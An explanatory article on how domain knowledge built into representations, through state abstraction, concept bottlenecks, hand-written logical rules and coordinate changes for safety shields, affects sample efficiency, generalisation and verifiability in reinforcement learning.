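# Building domain knowledge into the representations of learning systems: effects on generalisation and safety

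## What it means to build knowledge into a representation

A machine learning system infers a rule from examples, or from trial and error, and then applies that rule to new cases. Many different rules fit the same finite set of data, so every learner also relies on assumptions that favour one rule over the others. Researchers call these assumptions the learner's inductive bias. A preference for simple rules is an inductive bias, and so is the assumption that a cat in a photograph is still a cat when it sits further to the left.

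Domain knowledge is what people know about a task before they look at any training data, such as a physical law, a rule of a game or which objects matter. Engineers can use this knowledge to choose a model's inductive bias, and one place to build it in is the representation, the form in which the model holds its input. A low-resolution photograph of a billiard table has a million pixels. A list of sixteen balls, each with two position coordinates and two velocity components, describes the same table in 64 numbers, and a system that works from the list cannot be misled by the colour of the cloth.

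People who build knowledge into a representation tend to claim that the system learns faster or generalises better, and that its behaviour becomes easier to check. These two claims often appear together, but they need different evidence.

### States, actions, rewards and policies

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and error. *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer, 2023), a survey of ways to add knowledge to such agents, uses a taxi as its running example. The taxi drives around a city grid, picking up passengers and taking them to their destinations. The state s describes the current situation. Each action a either moves the taxi one cell north, south, east or west, or picks up or drops off a passenger. The taxi then receives a reward R(s, a), which is positive for a completed trip and slightly negative for each step, and the world moves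 to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a). The policy is the rule by which the taxi picks an action in each state, and training is a search for the policy that collects the most reward over time. Together, the states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities form a Markov decision process.

A full description of a city would include every parked car and street lamp, and an agent that treats each different description as a separate state has to learn what to do in each one. *Reinforcement Learning with Knowledge Representation and Reasoning* (Yu, Ye and Zhuo, 2023) notes that agents usually need millions of interactions even for fairly simple problems. A state abstraction is a function φ that reduces the number of states by mapping each detailed state s to an abstract state φ(s). The agent chooses its action based on φ(s) alone, so it treats two detailed states with the same value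 of φ in the same way.

In the taxi example, Mohan and colleagues suggest keeping only the taxi's cell, the passenger's destination cell and whether the taxi is carrying anyone. On a five-by-five grid, this gives 25 × 25 × 2 = 1,250 abstract states, regardless of how many lamps and parked cars the city has.

### When merging loses nothing

There is an exact condition under which merging is harmless. Take any two states s₁ and s₂ that φ maps to the same abstract state. For every action a they must have the same reward, R(s₁, a) = R(s₂, a), and for every abstract state z they must have the same total probability of landing in z:

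Σ P(s′ | s₁, a) = Σ P(s′ | s₂, a), where both sums run over the detailed states s′ with φ(s′) = z.

Dean and Givan (1997), in *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes*, gave an early statement of the transition half of this condition and an algorithm for finding the coarsest grouping that satisfies it. Such a grouping is usually called a bisimulation. *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026) traces the idea to work on Markov chains from 1960.

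The condition requires futures to match only when the distinctions inside each group are ignored. Suppose the taxi has a passenger aboard and is one block west of the destination, traffic delays it one time in five, and each step subtracts one point. The street lamps may be on or off. The first two rows below compare those two states, and the last two compare a different pair, in which the taxi is empty.

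| Detailed state | Action | Reward | Where the taxi ends up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger aboard, lamps lit | Drive east | −1 | At destination: 0.6 (lamps lit) + 0.2 (lamps out) = 0.8; same place: 0.2 |
| Passenger aboard, lamps out | Drive east | −1 | At destination: 0.1 (lamps lit) + 0.7 (lamps out) = 0.8; same place: 0.2 |
| Empty, passenger waiting at this corner | Pick up | −1 | Carrying a passenger: 1 |
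| Empty, passenger waiting three blocks away | Pick up | −1 | Carrying a passenger: 0 |

The lamps change the detailed probabilities but not the totals, so if the other five actions behave the same way, an abstraction can always ignore the lamps without any loss. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives a household example, in which the abstraction keeps the position and dirtiness of the dishes in a room and ignores the wallpaper.

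The three-item description of the taxi merges the second pair, even though that pair breaks the condition. Taken literally, the description records where the passenger wants to go but not where the passenger is waiting. An agent that sees only the merged state cannot tell when picking up will work, and more training would not help. Recording the waiting place fixes the abstraction but raises the number of states on the small grid from 1,250 to 25 × 25 × 26 = 16,250, since the passenger is either aboard or in one of 25 cells.

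Some looser standards for merging states are also safe. Walsh, Li and Littman, in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, compared five standards. The strictest is the condition above. The loosest merges states whenever they share a best action, which is not sufficient for an agent that still has to find that action. In their small grid world, each state has an X position, a Y position, a colour and a counter. Merging states that agree on the best action and its value let the agent ignore the colour and the counter. Merging on the best action alone left only X, and standard planning on that reduced problem produced a worse policy than the best one in the full problem. States with the same best action can differ in how much that action is worth, so a planner that merges them misjudges the routes leading to them.

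Exact merging is rarely possible in practice, so engineers accept approximations. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Mustakim and Lehnert, 2026) describes the resulting trade-off: with too few abstract states the agent cannot express a good policy, and with too many it reaches states in testing that it hardly visited in training.

### Knowledge in the data, the loss or the reward

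The representation is one of several places where domain knowledge can enter a learning system. In *Informed Machine Learning*, von Rueden, Mayer and colleagues (2019) sorted a large literature by where the knowledge enters. It can enter through the training data, for instance as extra examples from a simulation, or through the range of models the learner can express, as when an image network's architecture treats a pattern the same way wherever it appears. Engineers can also apply it at the end, by discarding predictions that contradict a known law.

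Knowledge can also be built into the loss function, the measure of error that training reduces. In von Rueden and colleagues' general form, the learner minimises a weighted sum of its error on the labelled examples, a penalty for complexity, and a measure of how badly its predictions violate the known equations. For example, water in a lake does not get less dense with depth, so the last term can penalise any prediction in which it does. That term needs no labels because it compares the predictions with the law rather than with measurements. In reinforcement learning, the reward can play a similar role. Mohan and colleagues mention giving an empty taxi a bonus for staying where passengers are common, but warn that such a bonus must not change which policy is best.

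These placements differ in how strictly the knowledge constrains the learner. A penalty or bonus acts only during training, on the cases that training includes, and the learner can trade it off against other terms. An abstraction still applies after training. A policy that depends only on φ(s) always treats merged states alike, even on inputs unlike anything in training. However, data cannot correct a mistake in φ. Enough contrary examples can outweigh a wrong law in the loss function, but the taxi cannot learn about a waiting place that its state leaves out, however many trips it makes.

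An early controlled test of knowledge added during training came from Silvestri, Lombardi and Milano (2020), in *Injecting Domain Knowledge in Neural Networks*. Their task was to complete a partly filled ten-by-ten Latin square, a grid in which no number may appear twice in a row or column. A neural network received the partial square and proposed one further entry. The score was the share of proposals from which a full solution was still possible. One network learned from examples alone. For the others, the researchers added to the loss the term

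λ Σ (Cⱼ(x) − fⱼ(x))²

where x is the partial square, fⱼ is the network's output for entry j, λ sets the weight of the term, and Cⱼ is 0 if a simple rule-checking procedure has ruled that entry out and 1 otherwise. One version of the procedure knew the rule for rows, and another knew the rules for both rows and columns.

With about 730,000 examples, the added knowledge helped noticeably, and the row rule alone brought half of the gain. With only 50,000, the network trained without rules did much worse, while the one trained with both rules lost little. That network also held up when all its training examples came from only 100 solved squares. Silvestri and colleagues then used the rules as a filter after training, removing forbidden entries before one was chosen. The filter greatly improved random guessing but did almost nothing for the trained networks, which still scored best. The researchers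 think the networks had learned from the examples which entries lead to a full solution, and a check for immediate clashes cannot show this. They tested one type of puzzle at one size, and they note that results might differ on other problems.

### Abstracted states, structured representations and simulators

Knowledge reaches what a system sees and reasons over by three main routes. State abstraction, which throws distinctions away, is one of them.

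Another way to build in knowledge is to keep the information but give it structure. A scene can become a list of objects with relations between them. A network can have a symmetry built in, so that rotating the input rotates the output in the same way, a property called equivariance. Or the system can pass its input through quantities that people have named, a design called the concept bottleneck. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh et al., 2020) describes this design as a function in two stages, f(x) = q(h(x)), where h maps the raw input x to a vector of concepts c, and q maps c to the output y. In an example from *Measuring What Matters* (2026), x is a photograph of a skin lesion, one of the concepts is whether the lesion shows streaks, and y is whether the patient has melanoma. A doctor who sees that the system has wrongly detected streaks can correct that value and rerun the second stage.

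It is a bottleneck because q receives only c. Many earlier models also used human-named concepts but left a side channel from the input to the output. *Concept Bottleneck Models* explains that nobody can change a single concept in isolation in such models. If the concepts take only the values yes and no, the second stage is also small enough to inspect completely. With ten concepts, for example, a person or program can check all 1,024 combinations. Many implementations instead pass on probabilities or other real numbers, as *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. Their possible combinations cannot be listed in full, and a number's exact value can carry information that the concept's name does not cover, which researchers call leakage.

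The remaining route is a simulator, a program that computes what happens next. Its results often serve as training data. For self-driving cars, von Rueden and colleagues cite simulated city streets in different weather and light. An agent can also plan with a simulator, using it as a world model, which predicts the results of actions. Either way, whoever writes the simulator decides which quantities it includes, and an agent can't learn about rain from a simulator that leaves it out.

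### Better learning and easier checking

Evidence that added knowledge improves learning comes from comparing systems that differ only in that knowledge. Mohan and colleagues count a method as more sample-efficient if it earns more reward than a baseline after the same number of steps. They measure generalisation by the gap in performance between the training tasks and separate test tasks. The gap alone can mislead, because an agent that does equally badly on both sets of tasks has a gap of zero, so the test score must also be good. Measuring out-of-distribution generalisation also requires test tasks that differ systematically from the training tasks.

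Evidence for easier checking is harder to define. The strongest kind is formal verification, which proves by computation that a system satisfies a stated property in every case its model allows. Here the added knowledge should make a new proof possible, reduce the computation needed, or make the proof valid for more situations. A weaker kind is evidence that people can follow what the policy does. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that researchers have no agreed measure of this. They rewrote policies as plain step-by-step programs, then used the time each took to compute one action as a proxy for the effort of tracing a single decision, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy. The two measures can differ because a large decision tree takes up many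 bytes, while any one decision follows a single path through it. Across roughly 40,000 policies, they found that more readable policies did not necessarily earn less reward, and that no type of policy offered the best balance on every task.

Either benefit can appear without the other. The Latin-square network trained on both rules needed far less data, but it was still opaque, and its training did not guarantee that it would never propose a forbidden entry. The filter guaranteed that no entry ruled out by its check would get through, but it barely improved the trained networks' scores. The corresponding device in reinforcement learning is a shield, which removes unsafe actions before the agent can choose them. Labelling parts of a representation with human concepts does not by itself make it checkable. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, 2021) found that the concepts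 in such models did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input.

With state abstraction, the two benefits coincide under the exact merging condition. Suppose the abstract state determines whether a situation is safe, and a policy on the abstract states has zero probability of moving from a safe state to an unsafe one. Then the same holds for every detailed state behind them, because each abstract transition probability is the total probability of moving from a detailed state to any of the states merged into the next abstract state. Zhang, Luo and Baltieri (2026) prove general results of this kind in *Compositional Behavioral Semantics for State Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, with conditions under which safety properties and value functions carry over between a detailed system and its abstraction.

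When states are merged only approximately, the representation can still help learning without supporting a safety proof. The performance bound of Mustakim and Lehnert weights each merging error by how often the agent visits the state, so a bad merge in a rare state has little effect on average. That weighting is sensible for judging learning, but a single rare state in which the abstraction is wrong is enough to make a safety proof fail.

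## Small abstract state spaces in the hot-and-cold game and Blocks World

The harm from having too few or too many abstract states is easiest to see in a task small enough to play by hand. Mustakim and Lehnert use the children's game of hot and cold, in which a searcher looks for a hidden object and hears only whether the last step led closer to it. Their agent walks an infinite grid, moving one cell north, south, east or west at a time. It never sees its position, but after each move it receives a warm signal if it is nearer the goal and a cold signal if it is farther away. The agent trains from starting points within three steps of the goal and is tested from much farther out, at 50 steps for example, so it cannot succeed by remembering the cells in which it trained.

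### Eight directions at any distance

Suppose the goal is 30 columns east and 20 rows north of the start. The agent steps east and gets warm, then steps north and gets warm again, so the goal must lie to the north-east. It keeps alternating east and north, getting warm each time, until it has taken 20 steps each way and is in the goal's row. It cannot tell this yet, so it continues alternating. The next step east is warm, but the next step north is cold, so the agent steps back south and gets warm. Its last four moves (north warm, east warm, north cold, south warm) show that the goal is in its current row and must be due east. The agent reaches it in nine more steps. The walk takes 52 moves, two more than the shortest possible route.

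At each point the agent needed to know only which of eight directions the goal lay in: the four compass points and the four diagonals. If the goal is to the north-east, the best move is the same at three steps away as at three thousand. A policy that stored the best move for each cell would learn moves for the 24 cells within three steps of the goal but have none for the 200 cells exactly 50 steps away.

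Because the agent cannot see its position, the abstraction here works on histories. The function φ maps the agent's full history of actions and observations, which can grow without limit, to one of a few abstract states. To see how the number of abstract states affects performance, Mustakim and Lehnert tried a family of simple abstractions that keep only the last k moves and signals. For each short history that could arise from a training start, they counted how often each action was the best one in the underlying grid cells and stored the counts in a lookup table. During testing, the agent picked actions in proportion to these counts. If the table had no entry for its recent history, it moved at random.

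From 50 steps away, a memory of four moves worked best. A memory of one or two moves often left the direction unclear. With more than four, the agent repeatedly met histories that weren't in the table, which caused the extra mistakes. An agent that starts three steps away and walks straight to the goal gets three warm signals, while one that starts 50 steps away can get dozens in a row. The agent made more mistakes when it started farther away, but not relative to the distance.

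The experiment did not include the eight-direction abstraction. Each remembered move multiplies the possible histories by eight (four moves times two signals), so a four-move memory allows up to 4,096 abstract states. The researchers filled the table by enumerating cases instead of having an agent learn by trial and error. This separates the effect of the abstraction from the effect of too little training, but it does not show whether a learning agent would find a good abstraction or use one well.

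Mustakim and Lehnert built a second example the same way. An agent in a corridor sees a sign at the start that points left or right towards the goal, then sees nothing until it arrives. Three abstract states are enough: "the sign said left", "the sign said right" and "at the goal". With these states, a policy learned in short corridors is optimal in corridors of any length. When the table used the full history instead, performance soon fell to the level of random moves, because histories of five or ten steps never occurred in training. The abstraction cannot make up for missing experience, so an agent that trains only with signs pointing right cannot learn what a left sign means.

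### From errors in the model to errors in value

Why should a policy that is good in an abstract model be any good in the real task? The standard tool for answering this is a simulation lemma, which turns one-step errors in a model into an error in long-run value. The value of a policy is the total reward it expects to collect, where a reward that comes t steps later counts γᵗ times as much, for a discount factor γ below 1. Mustakim and Lehnert prove that, for any fixed policy,

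error in value ≤ (ε_r + (γ/2) · V_max · ε_p) / (1 − γ)

Here ε_r is the error in the predicted reward for a single step. The error in the predicted next state, ε_p, is the sum of the absolute differences between the true and predicted probabilities of each next state. If the model puts 0.005 of probability on the wrong state, one state has 0.005 too much and another has 0.005 too little, so ε_p is 0.01. The formula halves ε_p because it counts the misplaced probability twice. V_max is the largest value any policy could have, so it is also the most value that ending up in the wrong state could lose. Dividing by 1 − γ adds up the errors over all future steps, since 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

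If γ = 0.9, V_max = 10 and both errors are 0.01, the transition term is 0.45 × 10 × 0.01 = 0.045. Adding the reward error gives 0.055, and dividing by 0.1 gives 0.55. The model's estimate of the policy's value is therefore off by at most 0.55 on a scale that runs to 10. The transition error contributes 0.45 to this bound.

The bound weakens quickly as the horizon grows. With γ = 0.99 and the same maximum reward per step, V_max rises to 100. With the same two errors of 0.01, the bound is now 50.5, about half of V_max.

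Older versions of the lemma used the worst error in any state. Here both errors are averages weighted by how often the agent visits each state, which permits far more merging. Suppose an agent in a corridor starts N cells to the right of a goal that gives a reward, and walks left. Merging every cell except the goal into one abstract state produces a large error at the cell next to the goal, where a step left ends the task. But the agent spends only one step there, so the average error is small for large N. The drawback is that the averages depend on the policy. If the agent always walked right, merging the whole corridor into one state, including the goal, would produce no error.

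### Approximation error and estimation error

The main theorem applies this reasoning to an agent that trains from one set of starting states and is tested from another. It uses two kinds of error to bound how much value the agent loses in the test task compared with the best possible policy. Each error has the same form as the numerator in the simulation lemma.

The approximation error is the mismatch between the detailed test task and its abstract version. It is large when the abstraction merges situations that require different predictions. The estimation error is the mismatch between the abstract versions of the training and test tasks. Extra training cannot remove it, because even an agent with unlimited data would learn only the training task.

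Fewer abstract states tend to lower the estimation error because training is more likely to reach all of them. Mustakim and Lehnert give a formula for the expected share of test time that an agent spends in abstract states it never saw in training: (n − 1)/(T + n − 1), where n is the number of abstract states and T is the number of training steps. After 1,000 steps, this share is 0.7 per cent for eight abstract states and 80 per cent for 4,096. The formula assumes that the visit frequencies in training and testing are unrelated random draws. Related tasks usually share many of their frequently visited states, so these figures show the direction of the effect but don't reliably predict its size.

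The approximation error instead falls as abstract states are added, since an engineer can always reduce it by splitting a group whose members behave differently. Adding the two errors gives a U-shaped curve, with the best number of abstract states somewhere in the middle. The exact shape is less certain. The paper gives a rate at which the approximation error shrinks, but the lemma behind it supports only a slower rate for rewards, and its bound for transitions does not shrink beyond a handful of states.

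The simulation lemma and the main bound hold for any task that fits their definitions, but a bound can be far from the actual loss. If all the corridor's cells except the goal are merged and the abstract model averages over the cells visited, a step left reaches the goal one time in three when the agent starts three cells away, and one time in fifty when it starts fifty away. With γ = 0.9 and V_max = 10, this difference makes the estimation term alone exceed 10, which is more than any policy could lose. Yet walking left is the best policy at both distances. A large bound is therefore little evidence of how well the policy will perform in the new task, although a small one guarantees good performance.

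### Writing the abstraction as logical rules

Mustakim and Lehnert leave the design of algorithms that find such abstractions to later research. The oldest alternative is for a person to write the abstraction by hand. In 2004 Martijn van Otterlo proposed a framework for this called CARCASS. Each abstract state in CARCASS consists of a logical description of a situation and the kinds of action available in it. The descriptions form an ordered list, and the first one that fits the current situation applies.

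Van Otterlo wrote these lists in the programming language Prolog. Bankosegger, Eiter and Oetsch (2026), in *Answer-Set-Programming-based Abstractions for Reinforcement Learning*, moved them to answer-set programming, in which the programmer states facts, rules and constraints and a solver looks for a set of conclusions that satisfies them all. One of their two test domains is Blocks World, a classic planning puzzle in which an agent moves one block at a time to build a given tower. Twenty blocks can stand in more than 10²⁰ different arrangements. The researchers cover all of them with six abstract states. The first, in simplified notation, is:

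`incomplete(Base, Top), clear(Top), goal(Next, Top), clear(Next) → { move(Next, Top), other }`

The left side of the rule describes a partly built tower that is correct so far. Its highest correct block is Top, the finished tower should have Next on Top, and nothing stands on either block. The right side lets the agent either put Next on Top or make some other legal move. Top and Next are variables that can match any blocks, so the same rule works with three blocks or twenty. For example, if block 1 stands on block 0 as it should, and block 2 lies free on the table and belongs on block 1, then Top is 1 and Next is 2.

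Four of the other abstract states cover cases where this does not apply. The tower may have misplaced blocks on it, the next block may be under others, or the tower may not exist yet, with its first block either free or buried. The sixth covers everything else, which in practice means a finished tower.

The agent then learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of estimates Q(z, a), one for each abstract state z and abstract action a. After every move, which brings a reward R and leads to a new abstract state z′, it updates one entry:

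Q(z, a) ← Q(z, a) + α · (R + γ · max Q(z′, ·) − Q(z, a))

The step size α sets how far the old estimate moves towards the new evidence. When an abstract action such as "other" covers several real moves, the program picks one of them at random.

The second domain is MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds with rooms, doors, keys and hazards, whose layout can change between episodes. The rules do more here than in the first domain. They infer the layout of the rooms and compute a shortest route through the objects the agent must reach, such as a key, then a door, then the goal. The abstract state describes only the next stop on this route: which way the agent faces, roughly where the next object lies, whether the agent is touching it and whether the agent is in a doorway. A separate state for "something dangerous is straight ahead" comes first in the list. There are 757 abstract states in total.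 The rules also remove pointless actions, such as trying to pick up a key when there is no key in front of the agent.

Bankosegger and colleagues ran each experiment 20 times with the rules and 20 times without them. The table gives medians over those runs.

| Task | First episode with a positive return, with rules | Successes in last 500 episodes, with rules | Successes in last 500 episodes, without rules |
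|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks World, 20 blocks | 376 | 97% | 0% |
| MiniGrid, Door Key | 68 | 100% | 2% |
| MiniGrid, Multi Room | 133 | 100% | 3% |
| MiniGrid, Four Rooms | 287 | 100% | 4% |

In MiniGrid, success means any return above zero. In Blocks World, it means doing at least as well as the worst case of a naive strategy that puts every block on the table and then builds the tower. Learning took longer to settle than the first column suggests. In Four Rooms, for instance, the median return stayed above zero only after episode 3,137.

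The gap is enormous, but the comparison is weak. Without the rules, Q-learning stores a separate entry for every exact arrangement and action, and in a space of 10²⁰ arrangements it almost never sees the same one twice. The experiments did not include a neural network, which can generalise between similar states without anyone writing rules. The rules also already contain much of the solution. The Blocks World list draws on published algorithms for the puzzle, so the agent only has to learn which of a few well-chosen options is best in each of six situations. The results show that this knowledge makes a learner that would otherwise fail effective within a few hundred episodes, but not how much it would add to a stronger one.

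A person can check a table with six rows by reading all of it. Bankosegger and colleagues also prove that their encoding preserves the meaning of the original CARCASS rules, but the proof doesn't cover the agent's behaviour. They point out that Q-learning on abstract states is not guaranteed in general to converge, or to find the best policy if it does.

### Who writes the rules, and what a bad merge does

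Whoever writes the rules must already know a good deal about the task. *Lost in abstraction* (Starre, 2025), a doctoral thesis on combining abstraction with learned models, points out that seeing which states behave alike requires knowledge of how the environment works, which a reinforcement learning agent normally lacks. Puzzles with known solution methods are an easy case. In an earlier thesis on the same approach, *ASP-based abstractions for reinforcement learning*, Bankosegger (2025) concluded that its usefulness in real applications still needed testing.

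Writing the domain knowledge can be partly automated. In *Sample-Efficient Neurosymbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Veronese, Farinelli and Meli (2026) take partial policies that an agent has learned in simple tasks, express them as logical rules, and use the rules to steer exploration and adjust action values in harder tasks. Language models can also propose abstractions.

Hand-written rules rarely meet the exact condition for lossless merging, which Zhang and colleagues call a strong requirement, and the Blocks World rules do not meet it. When misplaced blocks cover the tower, one abstract action moves the top one onto any other free block. Sometimes this is harmless, and sometimes it buries the block the agent needs next. The table has one entry for both cases, so the agent learns their average. Bankosegger and colleagues accept this because the abstraction's size does not grow with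 the number of blocks, and they state that the abstraction does not preserve the best policy.

A worse merge can make the task unsolvable for some policies. In Starre's example, a robot on a three-by-three grid has to carry coffee from the left column to a researcher on the right. An abstraction that keeps only the robot's column cuts nine states to three and loses nothing useful, because the robot should move right whatever row it is in. If there is a rubbish bin in the central cell, moving right from the left column still works in the top and bottom rows but always fails in the middle one, and the robot cannot tell the rows apart. If its rule for that column is "move right", it will push against the bin forever whenever it starts in the middle row. If its rule is "move up", it will never leave the column. Choosing between the two at random would eventually get it to the researcher.

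The merge also distorts the robot's estimate of how often "move right" succeeds, because that estimate now depends on which rows the robot visited, and therefore on its own earlier choices. Most guarantees for agents that learn a model assume that the next state depends only on the current state and action. That assumption fails when the abstraction hides the row. Starre warns that agents ignoring this problem can learn a policy far from optimal.

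Merging states does less harm when they have nearly the same rewards and transitions. Starre proves that an agent can still learn an accurate abstract model in this case, even though its samples are no longer independent. His experimental results are also consistent with the trade-off described above. Abstract models sometimes outperformed the full model even when they left out information that the best policy needs, partly because planning with them was faster and partly because they pooled experience that the full model kept separate. This advantage is greatest when data are scarce, and the full model can overtake the abstract models with enough data.

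Like the earlier taxi, though, the coffee robot cannot make up for the missing information with more data. Anyone can read its three-line policy: move right, move right, hand over the coffee. But a reader who does not know about the bin would find nothing wrong with it.

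## A safety filter for a bouncing ball, computed in energy coordinates

The coffee robot's policy lists actions but leaves out their consequences. Engineers who build a shield work out the dangerous consequences in advance, from a model of the system. The policy behind the shield can be a neural network that nobody understands, because the guarantee holds whichever allowed action the network picks. (Proving that a trained policy is safe by itself is a separate task.)

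A system with continuous quantities such as height and speed has infinitely many states, so engineers must sort these into a finite number of groups before they can compute a safety filter. *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2024) showed that the coordinates used for this grouping can determine whether the computation succeeds.

### Marking the unsafe cells

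The usual algorithm has five steps:

1. Divide the state space into a grid of rectangular cells.
2. Mark every cell that contains at least one unsafe state.
3. For each unmarked cell and each action, find all the cells that the system could reach in one time step from anywhere in the cell. If every action could reach a marked cell, mark this cell too.
4. Repeat step 3 until a full pass marks nothing new.
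5. In each unmarked cell, allow only the actions that cannot reach a marked cell.

The procedure always stops, since there are finitely many cells and it never removes a mark. When it stops, every unmarked cell has at least one allowed action, and allowed actions lead only to unmarked cells. An agent that starts in an unmarked cell therefore never enters an unsafe state. The algorithm is deliberately pessimistic, treating each step as a move in a game against an opponent who picks the worst starting point in the cell and the worst outcome the model permits.

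The shield's model needs to include only what matters for safety. *Formal Methods for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) gives the example of a Pac-Man game in which the player collects coins and must avoid a ghost. The coins affect the reward but not the danger, so the model can leave them out. The agent still sees the coins and learns to collect them.

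### A square grid around a circular path

The first example of Brorholt and colleagues is an object that circles the centre of a square map at a constant distance. The map runs from −2 to 2 in both directions and has a round obstacle in the middle. In one time step the object moves from (x, y) to about

(0.36x + 0.93y, −0.93x + 0.36y)

which is a clockwise turn of 69 degrees. The only action is to carry on. An object that starts outside the obstacle never hits it, so everything outside the obstacle is in fact safe.

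If we divide the map into 16 unit squares and the obstacle's radius is less than 1, the obstacle touches the four squares around the centre, and the algorithm marks these first. The square with x between 1 and 2 and y between 0 and 1 contains the point (1, 0). One step takes that point to (0.36, −0.93), which is outside the obstacle but inside a marked square, so the algorithm marks the whole starting square. It marks the other seven non-corner squares along the sides of the map for the same reason. The top right corner square contains (1, 1), which moves to (1.29, −0.57), inside one of the squares just marked. After two passes the algorithm has marked all 16 squares, so no shield exists on this grid.

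Squares fit a round obstacle badly. They also fit circular motion badly, so every pass adds to the area wrongly marked. Smaller squares reduce both errors, but halving the side length quadruples the number of squares.

Polar coordinates remove both. They describe each point by its angle θ and its distance from the centre, r = √(x² + y²), so the obstacle becomes a straight strip along the bottom of the grid, where r is small. The one piece of domain knowledge used here is that r stays constant as the object circles. Each cell therefore leads only to cells in its own row, so no unmarked cell can reach a marked one and the first marking is final.

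### The ball's energy

*Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) had earlier used a bouncing ball as its main test case. The state is the ball's height p in metres and its velocity v in metres per second, with upward velocities positive. Each bounce removes a random 3 to 15 per cent of the ball's speed. Ten times a second, a player may hit the ball downwards, but a hit works only at a height of four metres or more. A hit speeds up a ball falling slower than 4 m/s to exactly 4 m/s, and has no effect on one already falling faster. It sends a ball rising at speed v back down at between 0.9v + 4 and v + 4. The player must keep the ball bouncing with as few hits as possible. A state is unsafe if the ball has practically come to rest on the ground.

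In height and velocity this task needs a very fine grid. The 2024 paper replaces height with mechanical energy, which for a ball of one kilogram is

E = 9.81p + v²/2

The first term is the energy due to height and the second is the energy due to motion. While the ball moves freely, the first term changes at a rate of 9.81v and the second at a rate of −9.81v, so their sum stays constant. A ball at rest five metres up has E = 9.81 × 5 + 0 = 49.05. After falling two metres, it is moving at 6.264 m/s, and E = 9.81 × 3 + 6.264²/2 = 29.43 + 19.62 = 49.05 again.

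Energy also determines whether the player can still save the ball. A ball needs E = 9.81 × 4 = 39.24 to reach four metres, and with any less it will never again be high enough to hit. If a ball keeps 85 per cent of its speed in a bounce, it keeps 0.85², or about 72 per cent, of its energy. If the player does not hit the ball from the example before it lands, its energy may drop from 49.05 to 35.4, enough to reach only 3.6 metres. The shield therefore cannot allow the player to wait until the ball lands.

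The boundary of these lost states is the curve p = 4 − v²/19.62 on a grid of heights and velocities, and a freely moving ball follows similar curves across the cells. On a grid of energies and velocities, the boundary becomes a straight line at E = 39.24. A free ball then stays in the same energy row, losing 0.98 m/s of velocity every tenth of a second, until it bounces or the player hits it.

Brorholt and colleagues report that the change of coordinates reduced the grid from 520,000 cells to 650 and the computing time from 19 minutes to 1.3 seconds. The cell counts are directly comparable, but the times are not, because the 19 minutes comes from the 2023 experiments, which used a grid of 3.6 million cells. The same method took 2 minutes 14 seconds on a grid of 900,000 cells.

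A fairer comparison appeared a year later. *UPPAAL COSHY* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool that automatically computes shields for models written in Uppaal, a program for modelling and verifying timed systems. The tool used 1,430,000 cells and took 218 seconds with height and velocity as coordinates, compared with 1,300 cells and 5 seconds with energy and velocity. Both counts include a second copy of the grid for balls that have stopped. On this evidence, the new coordinates cut the number of cells about a thousandfold and the time about fortyfold.

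Energy alone would not be enough, because two balls with the same energy can be on opposite sides of the four-metre line. Adding velocity as the second coordinate resolves this, since p = (E − v²/2)/9.81 gives exactly one height. Adding height instead fails, because E and p determine the ball's speed, √(2(E − 9.81p)), but not whether it is moving up or down. A ball at three metres with E = 49.05 may be rising at 6.26 m/s, with a chance for the player to hit it near the top, or falling at 6.26 m/s, with a bounce to come first. Above four metres, a hit may add energy to a rising ball or do nothing to a fast-falling one. The algorithm has to assume the worse case in every cell, and when the researchers tried energy and height, it marked the entire grid.

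### A satellite and a balancing pole

The saving depends on how much of the boundary between safe and unsafe states becomes straight in the new coordinates. Brorholt and colleagues turned the circling object into a satellite that can also move slightly inwards or outwards at each step. It must avoid several small round obstacles and stay within a distance of 2 from the centre. Polar coordinates reduced the grid from 176,400 cells to 27,300 and the computation time from 2 minutes 41 seconds to 10 seconds. The gain is smaller than for the ball because the obstacles away from the centre are not straight strips in polar coordinates. Each has a tapering tail of states from which the satellite can no longer avoid it by going straight ahead, and the grid needs small cells to follow these tails. The polar shield was also more accurate around the central obstacle, where the original shield had wrongly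 treated going straight ahead as unsafe across a wide area.

The researchers knew of no helpful conserved quantity for the third task, the cart-pole problem, in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole within 12 degrees of vertical. Safety depends only on the pole's angle θ and its angular velocity ω, so the shield can ignore the cart's position. On a 20 by 20 grid in θ and ω, the algorithm eventually marked every cell. The researchers therefore stopped it after three passes, when the marks still showed the rough shape of the safe region, a curved band. To flatten the band, they fitted a cubic curve c(θ) through its middle and replaced ω with ω − c(θ), the distance from that curve. In the new coordinates 400 cells were enough, the same number that had failed before, while the original coordinates needed 900. Both computations took about half a second or less, so the practical saving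 was negligible. The example matters because the coordinates came from a short trial run instead of a law of physics.

Smaller grids also make shields easier to store and inspect. When the researchers rewrote the ball's shield as a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions about the state, the original version had 940 nodes and the energy version had 49, few enough to check by hand. *UPPAAL COSHY* describes another way to make a shield compact, by merging neighbouring cells that allow the same actions once the shield has been computed. This reduced the original grid's 1,430,000 cells to 2,972 regions, but it still requires computing the large grid first. With energy coordinates, merging reduced 1,300 cells to 79 regions.

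### Learning behind a shield

An agent without a shield has to learn safety and efficiency from the same reward, and it may sacrifice one for the other. When Brorholt and colleagues trained an agent only to use as few hits as possible, it learned never to hit the ball, which stopped bouncing in all 10,000 test runs. With the shield in place, the agent trained for the same goal used about 35 hits in two minutes, and none of its 10,000 runs was unsafe.

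Engineers can add the shield before training or apply it afterwards to a finished policy. Adding it before training worked better in the 2023 experiments. In a task where one car follows another as closely as it safely can, the agent trained with the shield had a cost 39 per cent lower than the agent shielded only after training. An agent trained without the shield may have learned a strategy that depends on actions the shield then blocks.

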